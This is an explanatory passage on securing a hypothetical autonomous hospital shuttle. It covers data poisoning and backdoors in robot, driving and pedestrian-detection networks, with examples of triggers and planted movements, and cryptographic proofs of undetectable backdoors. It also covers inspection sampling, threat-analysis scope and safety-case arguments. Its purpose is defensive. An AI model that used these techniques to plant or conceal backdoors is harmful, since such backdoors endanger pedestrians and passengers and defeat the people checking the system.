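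Making a robot perform a movement the attacker chose is harder than making it freeze. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, argues that backdoors suit this aim better than altered inputs, because training can teach the model an action it could not perform before. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a test of a real robot arm on four tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. In 80 trials with the trigger present, the arm failed at its instructed task 72 times and completed the attacker's movement 46 times. In 80 trials without the trigger, it completed its task only 48 times.

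Neither robot was close to the reliability a safety case would need. Their frequent ordinary failures might help an attacker, since an operator used to seeing the arm fail will not suspect a backdoor.

Backdoors have also worked on more reliable robots. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used objects common in industrial workspaces as triggers. The backdoored arms sorted and packed parts correctly in up to 10 of 10 runs when no trigger was present, but when one was, they dropped a screw or a reel of solder wire in mid-lift, also in up to 10 of 10. A demonstration in *TMT* (2026) used an aubergine as the trigger. The robot was told to put a carrot in a pot, but with the aubergine on the table it picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace.

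Poisoning does not always work this easily. In a simulated comparison in *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker paired a trigger with random movements in the training data. The resulting models failed at every task, with or without the trigger, so any acceptance test would have exposed them. The paper's main method assumes the attacker controls the training process. On the same model and tasks, the success rate stayed between 93% and 100% without the trigger and fell to 5% or less with it. An outside trainer can therefore be a greater danger than someone who can only add data.

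The evidence is thinner for road vehicles. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that a traffic cone worked as a trigger in four real driving scenes, and it also used patches of mud as triggers. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a network that predicts the next moments of a driving video. A second program plans the route from these predictions. In the poisoned clips, a delivery rider in yellow appears in the opening frames and then disappears, so the network learns to predict a clear road after seeing such a rider. The experiments covered only one such system, and the vehicle's movements did not affect what it saw next, so the results do not show whether a car would have hit the rider.

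### The chance of finding one by looking

Suppose the invented shuttle's training set contains a million pictures, of which an attacker has altered 250. An inspector examines 1,000 pictures chosen at random and recognises any altered one. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.22,

or 22%. For a 95% chance, the number n of pictures has to satisfy

(1 − 0.00025)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 12,000.

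Inspecting 12,000 pictures at ten seconds each takes 33 hours, which is little time for a vehicle programme. Inspecting 1,000 supports only a weak claim. If the inspector finds no altered ones, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3,000 of the million are altered, which is 12 times the number in this example.

The required sample size depends mostly on the assumption that the inspector recognises an altered picture. If r is the share of altered pictures they recognise, the sample size is roughly 12,000/r, which rises to about 120,000 if they recognise only one in ten. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that clean-label attacks have to pass a human check. For those attacks, r may be close to zero, and the sample size grows without limit as r approaches zero. The *BadDreamer* clips are difficult for a different reason.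 Their later frames are unaltered footage of a real road, so an inspector who looked at those frames one by one would find nothing wrong. The inspector has to watch the whole clip to notice that the rider has disappeared.

Altered items are also harder to find when there are fewer of them. If three pictures in a million are altered, a team has to check about 632,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If three of 323 demonstrations are altered, as in Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the team has to watch 204 for the same chance, so it may as well watch them all.

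Knowing which pictures to check helps far more than checking more of them. Suppose 50 labellers each handled 20,000 of the shuttle's pictures, and all 250 altered ones came from the same person. If the team already suspects that person, checking about 240 of that person's pictures gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Without a suspect, the team would need to check 240 from each labeller, or 12,000 in total again.

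### What each measure misses

Inspection is therefore most useful alongside measures that limit who can alter the data or reduce the harm if somebody does. These are the main ones for the invented shuttle:

| Measure | What it can prevent or reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Data from an unknown source, and everything else from a source that turns out to be bad | Tampering by a source the team trusts |
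| Control of labelling | Missing and wrong boxes | Altered pictures with correct labels |
| Access control | Changes to stored data or weights by outsiders | Insiders, and scenes staged for the camera |
| Search for triggers | Visual patterns that reliably change the answer | Triggers of a kind the search does not cover |
| Retraining from trusted data | A backdoor in a network from outside | Poison in the trusted data |
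| Independent check without learning | A missed person, whatever the reason | Hazards the check cannot sense, and false stops |

Records of origin are useful mainly after someone discovers a problem, because the team can then find every picture from the same recording session or labeller and retrain without them. Each picture's record should stay with it through copying, cropping and resizing. SASWG also asks for the raw data to remain available so that the team can check whether this processing introduced an error.

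To check labelling, the team can have two people label some of the same pictures independently. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of an attack. SASWG gives the example of a person walking next to a bicycle, whom one labeller might reasonably call a pedestrian and another a cyclist. The team should first settle such cases in written instructions, so that the remaining disagreements stand out. If a labeller misses ordinary pedestrians only when they carry one kind of bag, the team should investigate.

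A search for triggers typically looks for a small change that produces the same wrong answer on many pictures. Finding one does not prove that someone planted it, since ordinary networks can have such weaknesses too. If the search finds nothing, either there is no backdoor or the search covered the wrong kind of trigger, and the team can't tell which. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a simulation study, the trigger is the way several other vehicles move. In *State Backdoor* (2026), it is in the robot arm's readings of its own position. Searching camera pictures would reveal neither. *TMT* proposes watching for backdoor behaviour while the robot works, which at least does not require guessing the trigger beforehand.

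"Retraining" can mean starting again from random weights or continuing from the acquired ones. Starting again removes whatever was in the old network, but it takes far more computation and loses the accuracy that made the network worth acquiring. Continuing is less certain to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened their backdoor at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, while *BadVLA* claims that its backdoor survives fine-tuning.

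An independent check that uses no learning, such as the shuttle's separate lidar brake, works even if nobody knows whether a backdoor exists. It stops the vehicle when it measures something solid in the way. The detector always misses someone carrying the trigger, so the chance that both systems miss that person rises from one in 100 million to the lidar's one in 10,000. The brake still prevents nearly all the collisions, but the people an attacker has chosen are protected by only one of the two barriers in the safety case. The brake also can't help if the backdoor makes the detector report people who aren't there, which could stop the shuttle across the ambulance entrance.

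### When cleaning removes real people

Data cleaning removes items that look unusual, as poisoned pictures often do. It can also remove genuine pictures of people in unusual situations. On a hospital site, these include patients with drip stands, people under blankets on trolleys, and someone who has fallen in the road.

Suppose the example training set of a million pictures includes 500 of people with drip stands. A cleaning program discards the 5,000 pictures that differ most from the rest. This removes 200 of the 250 altered pictures, which may well be enough to defeat the attack. It also removes 400 of the 500 drip-stand pictures. After retraining, the detector misses one in 50 people with drip stands, up from one in 1,000.

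If these patients make up one in 2,000 of the people the shuttle meets, the overall miss rate rises by

(1/50 − 1/1,000) × 1/2,000 ≈ 0.00001,

from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000. In a test on 30,000 pictures, the expected number of misses goes from 3 to 3.3, which nobody would notice. The same cleaning would probably remove drip stands from the test pictures too, and then the number might not rise at all.

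This argument is based on how cleaning works and on invented figures, so it cannot show how often real projects lose safety this way. But the precaution takes little effort. SASWG recommends looking at both typical and outlying samples within each class, and treats the presence or absence of rare situations as informative. A team can extend this by keeping the pictures it removes and having someone sort them into tampered, faulty and merely rare.

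The rare ones should go back into the training set once the team has confirmed their source. The team should also count each unusual group before and after cleaning and test the detector on each group separately. For drip stands, 1,000 test pictures would produce about one miss before cleaning and 20 after, a difference that is hard to overlook. The original data contained fewer than 1,000 such pictures, so the team may need to hold a recording session with volunteers.

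An attacker can also exploit cleaning thresholds. Someone who wants the detector to fail on drip stands could submit obviously doctored pictures of them and hope that the team discards the whole group. A rule that removes items only one at a time, and only for a stated reason, would prevent that.

### A backdoor that no practical test can find

Searching and cleaning both assume that tampering leaves some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that it need not. In their setting, a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company delivers the classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it change the answer for any input by altering the input slightly. "Undetectable" means that no program running in a feasible time can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably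 better than by guessing. They proved this for two levels of access to the classifier.

At the first level, called black-box, the customer can only submit inputs and see the answers. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the normal answer with one the company chooses. Finding such an input without the signing key is as hard as forging a signature, so in practice testing will not find one. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on the same assumption. A customer who could read the network's weights might still spot the checker.

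At the second level, called white-box, the customer sees every weight and all the training data. The main proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. The company runs the agreed training program on honest data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern, the customer would have to solve lattice problems of the kind used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A second construction, for another kind of single-layer network, relies on a different assumption. However, the company activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the pattern and use it on others.

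The result rules out a general test that would certify any acquired network as free of backdoors, but it does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable. The proofs assume an attacker who controls the training, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof applies only to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, so it does not cover a modern pedestrian detector. Later researchers extended the idea to arbitrary networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which remains impractical. Other schemes for modern networks have evaded a selection of known defences, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) distinguishes from a proof of undetectability.

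The constructions directly change the numbers that enter the classifier, but an attacker beside the shuttle's route would have to produce those numbers through a camera in changing light. The 2022 paper suggests that error-correcting codes could make the signature version tolerate some disturbance, but it contains no test with a camera.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently produce alterations that work better than the company's own, so the key gives no real advantage. Their own construction gives the key holder a very large advantage and works for deep networks. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. But the construction requires a fixed random first layer and restrictions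 on the later layers. Its effect is also different, because the key holder can find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, rather than make a small change to an input that causes the network to miss a pedestrian.

A defender may still be able to remove the effects of tampering without detecting it, which *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares to washing germs off your hands. The paper's simplest example is a program that adds two numbers but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The user repeats this with different values of u and takes the most common answer. Corrupting the program's answer for x + y doesn't help an attacker, because the user never has the program add x and y directly.

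This works because addition has a rule that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. The 2024 proofs cover functions with comparable structure, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody has such a rule for detecting pedestrians, since the answers for a set of random street scenes do not reveal whether a person is standing in a different one. The same paper explains why smoothing, the method behind certified robustness, is a poor defence here. Smoothing averages the answers for noisy copies of a picture, but a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for the picture and all its near copies, which makes the average wrong too. The 2022 paper proposed smoothing only for cases where the customer knows an upper limit on the size of the alteration.

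*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned data. If such an attacker installs a trigger rule with 250 labelled examples, the training process has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 250 examples, labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, could therefore run the same process and recover the rule, so the attacker can't use cryptography to hide it. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory. However, the defender first needs the examples, which may become available only after an accident, and the result concerns recovering the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

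### Accepting a network from a supplier

These results make the supplier's role more important than the test results it provides. If the shuttle's manufacturer trains the detector itself, it mainly has to worry about poisoned data and corrupted tools, which may leave traces. If someone else trained the detector, it could pass every available test and still have been tampered with in the way the 2022 paper describes.

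A manufacturer could verify the training instead of the network. The supplier would hand over the data, program and settings, and the manufacturer would repeat the training and compare the results. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the random numbers used in training need checking too, because their white-box attack tampers only with those. The manufacturer could supply those numbers itself. Repeating the training takes as much computation as the original, and small differences between computers can prevent an exact match. It would also reproduce the effects of any poisoned data. Cryptographic methods can prove that a supplier ran an agreed program correctly, but they add considerably to the supplier's work. They also suit a supplier that only rents out computers better than one paid for its expertise in designing the training.

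Fine-tuning an acquired network on the hospital's own pictures is the usual practice, but better accuracy on hospital scenes afterwards is no evidence that a backdoor has gone. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives identical answers and does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. A customer would notice if fine-tuning had no effect. A version that protected only the backdoor would be harder to notice, though the proof does not supply one.

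For the hypothetical shuttle, the manufacturer could reasonably accept a general-purpose network from a supplier that names its data sources, fine-tune it on pictures whose origin the manufacturer has recorded, and claim only the level of safety that the separate lidar brake can support if the detector misses someone completely. A rate of one pedestrian in 10,000 may not be good enough at 5 m/s. If it isn't, the team would have to improve the brake, lower the speed or train its own detector. It can compare the costs of these options without knowing whether the supplier is honest.

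## Deciding how much security analysis is enough

If a backdoor can pass every feasible test, testing cannot settle whether a supplier is honest. The rest of a security analysis is open-ended too, because there is always another attack to consider. A team therefore needs a reason to stop that it can defend to others, and it helps to know first how much of the analysis will be left undone.

### Counting the cases

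The safety analysis of the invented shuttle kept nine data flows and applied eight guide words. It also has to consider who might attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, sort attackers into five kinds by their access: an owner, a workshop, an unauthorised person with minutes or hours beside the vehicle, an analyst with a spare unit, and a remote intruder who can run code. For the shuttle, these could be hospital staff, a mechanic, a visitor, the buyer of a used shuttle and someone on the network. That makes

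9 × 8 × 5 = 360 cases,

or 60 hours of meetings at ten minutes each. Eight working days is a reasonable price for a vehicle that carries patients.

But an attacker can interfere with two flows at once, for example by covering the camera while jamming the lidar. Nine flows form 36 pairs, and each flow in a pair can go wrong in eight ways, so there are 36 × 8 × 8 × 5 = 11,520 cases. The numbers grow quickly from there:

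| Flows attacked together | Cases | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 360 | 60 hours |
| Two | 11,520 | 1,920 hours |
| Three | 215,040 | 35,840 hours |
| Any number | About 1.9 billion | About 320 million hours |

The pairs alone would take about a year of full-time meetings. Even these figures are too low, because one case can contain any number of attacks. For example, the case "camera, other than, visitor" covers every pattern that anyone could print on a coat.

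Software can speed up the work. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses language models to draw attack trees, diagrams that break an attack down into steps. Its developers report that companies have generated over 8,200 trees with it, and that penetration tests confirmed 11 attack paths that the tool had found in four vehicle projects. At ten seconds per case, such a tool would need 32 hours for the shuttle's pairs and more than 600 years for all the combinations. Somebody would still have to judge the results.

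### Why failure rates don't carry over

Safety engineers cannot examine every combination of faults either. They use failure rates to set aside the combinations that are too rare to matter. For the shuttle's camera and lidar, that would mean relying on the figure of one joint failure in 100 million encounters, which a single exploit can invalidate. If the team knows only that each channel fails once in 10,000 encounters, all it can say is that

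0 ≤ P(both fail) ≤ 1/10,000.

The upper limit is 10,000 times the figure for independent channels.

A safety controller protected against random faults may still be vulnerable to deliberate ones. Some controllers run the same program on two processor cores in lockstep and compare the results to detect faults. Breier and Hou cite research showing that even lockstep controllers certified to the strictest automotive safety level were susceptible to fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for example with a voltage pulse, to make it miscalculate.

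Attacks also have no natural rate to measure. A brake valve wears at much the same speed whatever the engineers decide, but an attacker who finds one route closed tries another. According to itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a software vendor's glossary entry, security ratings avoid probabilities of occurrence because attackers choose the path that takes the least effort.

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, nevertheless tried to calculate how attacks and faults combine. They used a copula, a function C that joins two separate probabilities into the probability of both events:

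P(both by time t) = C(F₁(t), F₂(t)).

Here F₁ is the probability that a driver-assistance system has had a random hardware fault by time t, and F₂ is the probability that an attack on it has succeeded. Hardware faults follow a standard lifetime curve with an average life of 12.5 years. Attack attempts become more frequent until a patch arrives, then decline. The parameter ρ sets the dependence between the two events, and is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to occur together. This dependence works in a similar way to that between two redundant channels failing together, though the problem is different.

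In one of their simulations, a hardware fault within 200 hours had a probability of 5.9%, and a successful attack had a probability of 44%. If the two were independent, both would happen 2.6% of the time. The probability of both was 5.4% with ρ at 0.65 and 0.2% with ρ at −0.65. Negative dependence is possible if, for instance, an attack makes the system switch to a backup.

The doubling in the simulation is close to the largest increase those inputs allow. Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens, so the joint probability could not exceed 5.9%, or 2.3 times the independent figure. For the shuttle's two channels, the same limit allows a 10,000-fold increase. A team that applied the simulation's factor of two to its own system could therefore badly underestimate its risk.

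The inputs are also weak. Li and colleagues fitted the growth in attack attempts to data from one hacking contest, in which 48 teams attacked 16 driver-assistance systems over 72 hours. No team succeeded, so Li and colleagues could not estimate a success rate from the contest and instead assumed a starting value of 3 in 100,000 per attempt. If the true value were a tenth of that, their model would put the chance of a successful attack at under 6% instead of 44%. They also report that no dataset records attacks and faults together in the same component, so ρ has to be chosen without data.

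The direction of these results is more useful than their size. Stronger dependence always increased joint failures, and earlier patches reduced them. In one weakly dependent case, releasing the patch after 48 hours instead of 24 doubled the probability of joint failure by hour 200. These results support patching quickly, but they would not justify a number in a safety case.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

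Suppose the invented shuttle passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the tests:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

The team can say with 95% confidence that the shuttle fails in fewer than about one case in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 100 million, the team would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

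Both statements assume that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the shuttle will meet. The failure rate is the total probability of all the inputs that cause a failure, so it depends on how often each input occurs. An attacker changes that frequency, for example by wearing the coat pattern that 30,000 random pictures would probably miss.

Equipment without a learned component can have similar weaknesses. In *Risk-Based Safety Scoping of Adversary-Centric Security Testing on Operational Technology*, Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues tested scanning tools on a laboratory model of a water tank. One tool sent the tank's controller a request to open a remote desktop session. The controller couldn't process the request, went into an error state and lost contact with the operator's panel, the pump and the valve until someone cut its power and reset it. A tank controller has no reason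 to receive such a request in normal service, so a random sample of its ordinary traffic would probably not include one.

Directed tests provide some evidence of how much effort an attack would take. If three specialists spend six weeks trying to disable an autonomous shuttle's brakes and fail, the team should report the people, time, tools and access involved, and should not convert the result into a failure rate.

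### Ranking attacks by the effort they take

Without usable probabilities, a team needs another way to decide what to examine first. Under the road-vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434, the team rates the feasibility of an attack as high, medium, low or very low. As *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains, a high rating means the attack takes little effort.

The most detailed of the standard's three example methods adds up scores for five kinds of difficulty. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Suppose that a well-timed voltage pulse makes the invented shuttle's controller skip its check on software signatures. These are the scores for the person who discovers the attack and for two people who copy it from a published description:

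| Difficulty | Discoverer with a used shuttle | Copier with a used shuttle | Copier visiting the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the shuttle | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
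| **Total** | **27: very low** | **8: high** | **18: medium** |

The controller is identical in all three columns. Breier and Hou found the same instability in the ratings of four real types of hardware attack. The ratings of three depended on the assumed attacker and state of knowledge. One of these three, an electromagnetic pulse aimed at a start-up or update check, received every rating from very low to high. For an attack with major impact, that range changes the risk value from 1 to 4 on a scale of 5.

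The standard's other two methods are also stable, but only because they give every attack that needs physical access the same rating. One is based solely on where the attacker has to be, and rates all such attacks as very low. The other multiplies four scores, and the score for physical access is so small that the product can never reach the next rating. Both methods therefore give an unprotected maintenance socket the same rating as a well-protected one.

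Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), who review such analyses as assessors, expect the three methods to disagree and different experts to choose different scores, which no scoring formula can correct. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, they compare the five-score method with HEAVENS, an older scheme that many companies still use. The two gave the same rating for 189 of 256 combinations of scores. This shows how often the formulas agree on identical inputs, but not that either predicts what attackers do.

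Looking up each attack in a catalogue would make the ratings more consistent. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) derives feasibility from the likelihood and skill level that a public catalogue lists for known attack patterns. The entries are general, though, so they can't reflect details like the lock on a particular shuttle's socket.

### Assuming that the attack succeeds

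A team can avoid guessing how much effort an attack would take by assuming that it has already succeeded. The team picks some of the flows, assumes the attacker controls them completely, and asks how badly anyone could be hurt and what would still protect them. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, notes that the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework makes minimising the impact of an attack one of its four objectives, along with managing risk, protecting against attacks and detecting them.

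This makes the list much shorter, because complete control covers all eight guide words at once and it no longer matters which of the five attackers has it. Nine flows can then form only 2⁹ − 1 = 511 sets. In the invented shuttle, a malicious update controls everything that the updatable software touches, so the team can examine updates once and leave them out of the other sets. That leaves 256 questions covering combinations of every size, or about 43 hours of work at ten minutes each.

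The answers tend to point to simple measures. If an attacker controls the drive commands, the electronic limiter still holds the shuttle to 5 m/s. Lowering the limit to 3 m/s on the crowded forecourt would cut the energy of a collision by 64%, whether or not an attacker caused it. Using a separate signing key for each hospital would stop an attacker with one stolen key from reaching all 50 shuttles.

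The method has three drawbacks. It doesn't show how an attacker would get in, so it can't help a team choose between a better lock and a better password. It can lead the team to spend heavily on preventing a combination that no attacker could achieve. It also depends on the attacker being unable to reach the remaining protection, which for the limiter means showing that it has no radio and no updatable software.

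### Learning from actual attackers

Evidence from past attacks can correct both kinds of ranking. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. A shuttle team with money for one improvement would probably do better to protect the maintenance socket than to buy a more resistant encryption chip. However, the sample is small, and researchers choose targets that make interesting papers, which may not be the ones a thief would choose.

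An absence of attacks is much weaker evidence. Suppose the 50 hypothetical shuttles run for a year and nobody attacks them. If attacks come at random, the team can be 95% confident only that the fleet's average is below three attacks a year. That limit is three times the rate assumed when weighing false alarms against attacks. The estimate also assumes that the team would have noticed an attack and that attackers will be no more interested next year.

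For the shuttle, it makes sense to start by ranking by consequence, because that ranking needs the fewest guesses and covers the most combinations. Effort scores are then useful for choosing between defences against the same harm, if the team calculates them both for the person who discovers an attack and for someone copying it after publication. Reports of real attacks may show that the team has ranked something too low, but a lack of reports is a poor reason to lower a ranking.

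### A rule for stopping

The team can stop when it has analyzed consequences from the worst down to a severity level it set in advance, stated how capable it assumed attackers to be, and listed what it left out and why. A named person then has to accept the remaining risk.

The capability statement should describe people and resources. For the hypothetical shuttle, it might specify up to three people with six months, a used shuttle, any equipment on open sale and one employee's login. "Attackers of moderate skill" would be too vague, since nobody could show that a given attack was beyond them. The statement should also assume that the attackers have read everything published so far, because a new publication can cut six months' work to a week.

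The team next orders the work by severity, starting with one person taking control of the whole fleet, then a single shuttle hitting a pedestrian, then a blocked ambulance. It might decide at the start to cover outcomes down to injuries that need hospital treatment, and leave lesser injuries to the ordinary safety analysis. It would spend 43 hours on the sets of flows and 60 on the single cases. It could then spend 50 hours on 300 pairs drawn at random from the 11,520. If none of them leads to a new safety requirement, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the pairs would, or about 115. The whole analysis takes about 150 hours, or four weeks of meetings.

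Random sampling is legitimate here because it estimates how much work is left undone. An attacker may still find one of the 115, so they belong in the list of exclusions:

| Left out | Reason | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with a government's resources | Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer could test against them | A warning from the police or the national cyber security agency |
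| Altering a chip inside the lidar | Anyone who can reach the lidar can blind it with tape | A new check that detects the tape |
| The other 11,220 pairs | None of the 300 in the sample led to a new requirement | A new connection between two flows |
| Scanning the brake controller on a working shuttle | The scan could disable the brakes, so testers use a spare controller | A controller that withstands the scan on the bench |

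The lidar entry uses what Breier and Hou call path dominance, which means that a sophisticated attack is irrelevant if a simple one achieves the same result. This reasoning holds only while the simple attack remains possible. Once the shuttle can detect tape, altering the chip may become the easiest way to blind the lidar, so each improvement to the defences can make an excluded attack relevant again.

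The scanning entry excludes a test, but an intruder could still send the same messages. Staves and colleagues made a similar exclusion for their water-tank controller, which three tools had disabled. They found a setting that let it withstand two of the tools but no remedy for the third, so they barred testers from using that tool's version-detection function on the controller. They also rank test environments from most to least accurate: live systems, test systems, physical models, digital copies and document reviews. A team that moves a test to a safer environment should therefore record that the evidence is weaker.

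Finally, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. Johnson lists inadequate processes for accepting risk and unclear responsibilities among the obstacles to coordinating safety and security. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company that retains a risk on the basis of assumptions records its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it may then monitor. The person who signs should have the authority to take the shuttles out of service, and should not be an analyst who wants to finish the analysis. They should sign a description of the harm, such as "someone who steals the signing key could drive every shuttle at this hospital into pedestrians at up to 5 m/s", because signing "residual risk: low" would not show that they understood what they were accepting.

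### When an exclusion is an excuse

One objection is that this rule rewards teams for justifying an incomplete analysis. A team short of time can describe a weak attacker, list the difficult cases as exclusions and get a manager to sign off. Two of the standard's three example methods even let a team dismiss every attack that needs physical access without examining the vehicle. Breier and Hou argue that this blanket exclusion contradicts the published attacks and UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to consider leftover debugging ports and the extraction of keys.

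A team that doesn't list its exclusions still leaves things out, but nobody can see what. One way for an assessor to test a written exclusion is to imagine the protection removed and check whether the stated reason would still be true. "Requires physical access, so feasibility is very low" would be just as true of a shuttle with an open socket, so it is not evidence of this shuttle's security. "The socket is behind a steel cover, and two testers with hand tools needed 25 minutes to open it" would no longer be true, and an assessor can ask for the test report.

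Breier and Hou propose a stricter rule for hardware. A team can't rate an attack step as difficult on a particular device until it has the required evidence. Depending on how much the step matters, that evidence is an argument that the device resists it, documentation of the resistance, or a test that demonstrates it. They applied the method to one reference design, so it is too early to say whether it leads to safer vehicles. The rule is still easy to adopt, and it reverses the usual incentive by giving a team that has done no work the worst rating instead of the most convenient one.

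An assessor should also ask for earlier versions of the list and the date of each exclusion, and compare them with the dates of test results and cost estimates. If the team assumed in March that attackers had six months, a tester broke in after a month's work in April, and the team then reduced the attackers' time to two weeks in May, it has fitted the attackers to the result. The assessor can also ask which exclusions the team has withdrawn, because a list that has only grown while the vehicle's software changes every month suggests that nobody rereads it.

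The assessor can then try to overturn a few exclusions, some chosen at random and others where the consequences would be worst. For the lidar chip, the assessor could tape over a lidar to see whether the shuttle detects the blockage. If it does, the stated reason for the exclusion is false and the exclusion must be dropped. Interviewing the person who accepted the risk takes even less effort. If that person cannot describe, without notes, who might be hurt and how, the acceptance is only a formality.

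## Writing the security argument into the safety case and keeping it valid

The person who accepts the remaining risk needs to see how the evidence supports the claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe, and a folder of test reports doesn't show that. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls for a dedicated argument showing how each documented result helps to rule out unreasonable risk. If the invented shuttle's folder contained a penetration test, a wiring inspection and 3,000 clean runs, a reader still couldn't tell which of them shows that passengers can get out of a locked cabin.

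### A claim tree for the shuttle

The top claim has to mention attackers. Safety cases often leave the system's surroundings implicit, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider inadequate once security is involved. They want the case to state who the attackers are, what resources they have, and which outside protections, such as a guarded perimeter, it relies on. For the invented shuttle, the team can copy the description of attackers from its stopping rule. The tree might look like this:

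- The shuttle is acceptably safe for carrying passengers at up to 5 m/s on this site, even if up to three people with six months, a used shuttle, any equipment on open sale and one employee's login attack it.
  - Attacks do not defeat the protections.
    - No command can drive the shuttle faster than 5 m/s.
    - The lidar brake works even if an update has corrupted the detector.
    - Ticketing, wifi and logs cannot reach the drive network.
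  - Security features do not create unacceptable hazards.
    - Security checks delay the brakes by at most 67 milliseconds.
    - Passengers and rescuers can open a locked door.
    - A false alarm does not leave the shuttle across the ambulance entrance.
  - The design addresses data-centred attacks on the pedestrian detector.
    - The shuttle stops for people whose clothing someone has altered.
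    - Tampering with training data or an acquired network cannot disable the lidar brake as well.

Each of the eight lowest claims needs evidence, the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim, and at least one rebuttal, meaning a finding that would defeat the claim:

| Claim about | Evidence | Assumption | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | Overspeed commands sent to a finished shuttle | Nobody opens the limiter's housing | A way to reset the limiter by radio |
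| Lidar brake | Braking tests with the detector switched off | The brake and detector share no software | A library that both use |
| Isolation | Wiring inspection and attempts to send drive commands | Installers add no cables later | A reply from the drive network |
| Delay | Worst-case timing on the shuttle's own computer | Network traffic stays within the tested load | One slower check in the service records |
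| Doors | Trials with the power off | Porters know where the outside release is | A porter who cannot find it |
| False alarms | Forced alarms along the whole route | The shuttle can reach a marked bay | A stop at the entrance |
| Altered clothing | Closed-site runs with patterns made using the weights | The pattern is no larger than a coat | A newly published pattern that works |
| Tampered data | Records of origin, repeat labelling and lidar brake tests | The lidar can sense the person | A trigger that also affects the brake |

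The rebuttals are specific so that somebody can check them. An engineer can look for "a library that both use" in the two lists of software components, but a tester would not know what to look for if the rebuttal were only "the detector might be insecure".

The lidar brake appears under three of the eight claims. It is the backup when an update corrupts the detector, when a coat pattern fools it, and when it has a backdoor. A tree shows these as separate supports, but if the brake fails, all three claims lose much of their support at once. The team should count how many claims each piece of evidence supports and check most carefully the pieces that support several.

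Bloomfield and colleagues describe three ways to justify safety: claims about how the system behaves, compliance with accepted standards, and an analysis showing that known vulnerabilities do no harm. They recommend combining these where it helps. They also match claims to entries in a public catalogue of security controls. For example, they match the claim that the device is configured properly to separation of duties, least privilege and control of configuration changes. This shows which controls could support a claim, but a team still needs evidence that those controls work on its own vehicle.

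### One case or two

The team can put security into the safety case or write a separate security case and link the two. Bloomfield and colleagues take the first approach, going through an existing safety case and deciding for each claim whether security changes the claim, the argument or the evidence. They then look for controls that could support the claim, work out how those controls would affect the design, and repeat the process. In their example, they add a top-level claim that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. For the invented shuttle, this would cover an intruder who uses a parked vehicle to get into the hospital's network and endangers patients who have never ridden in it.

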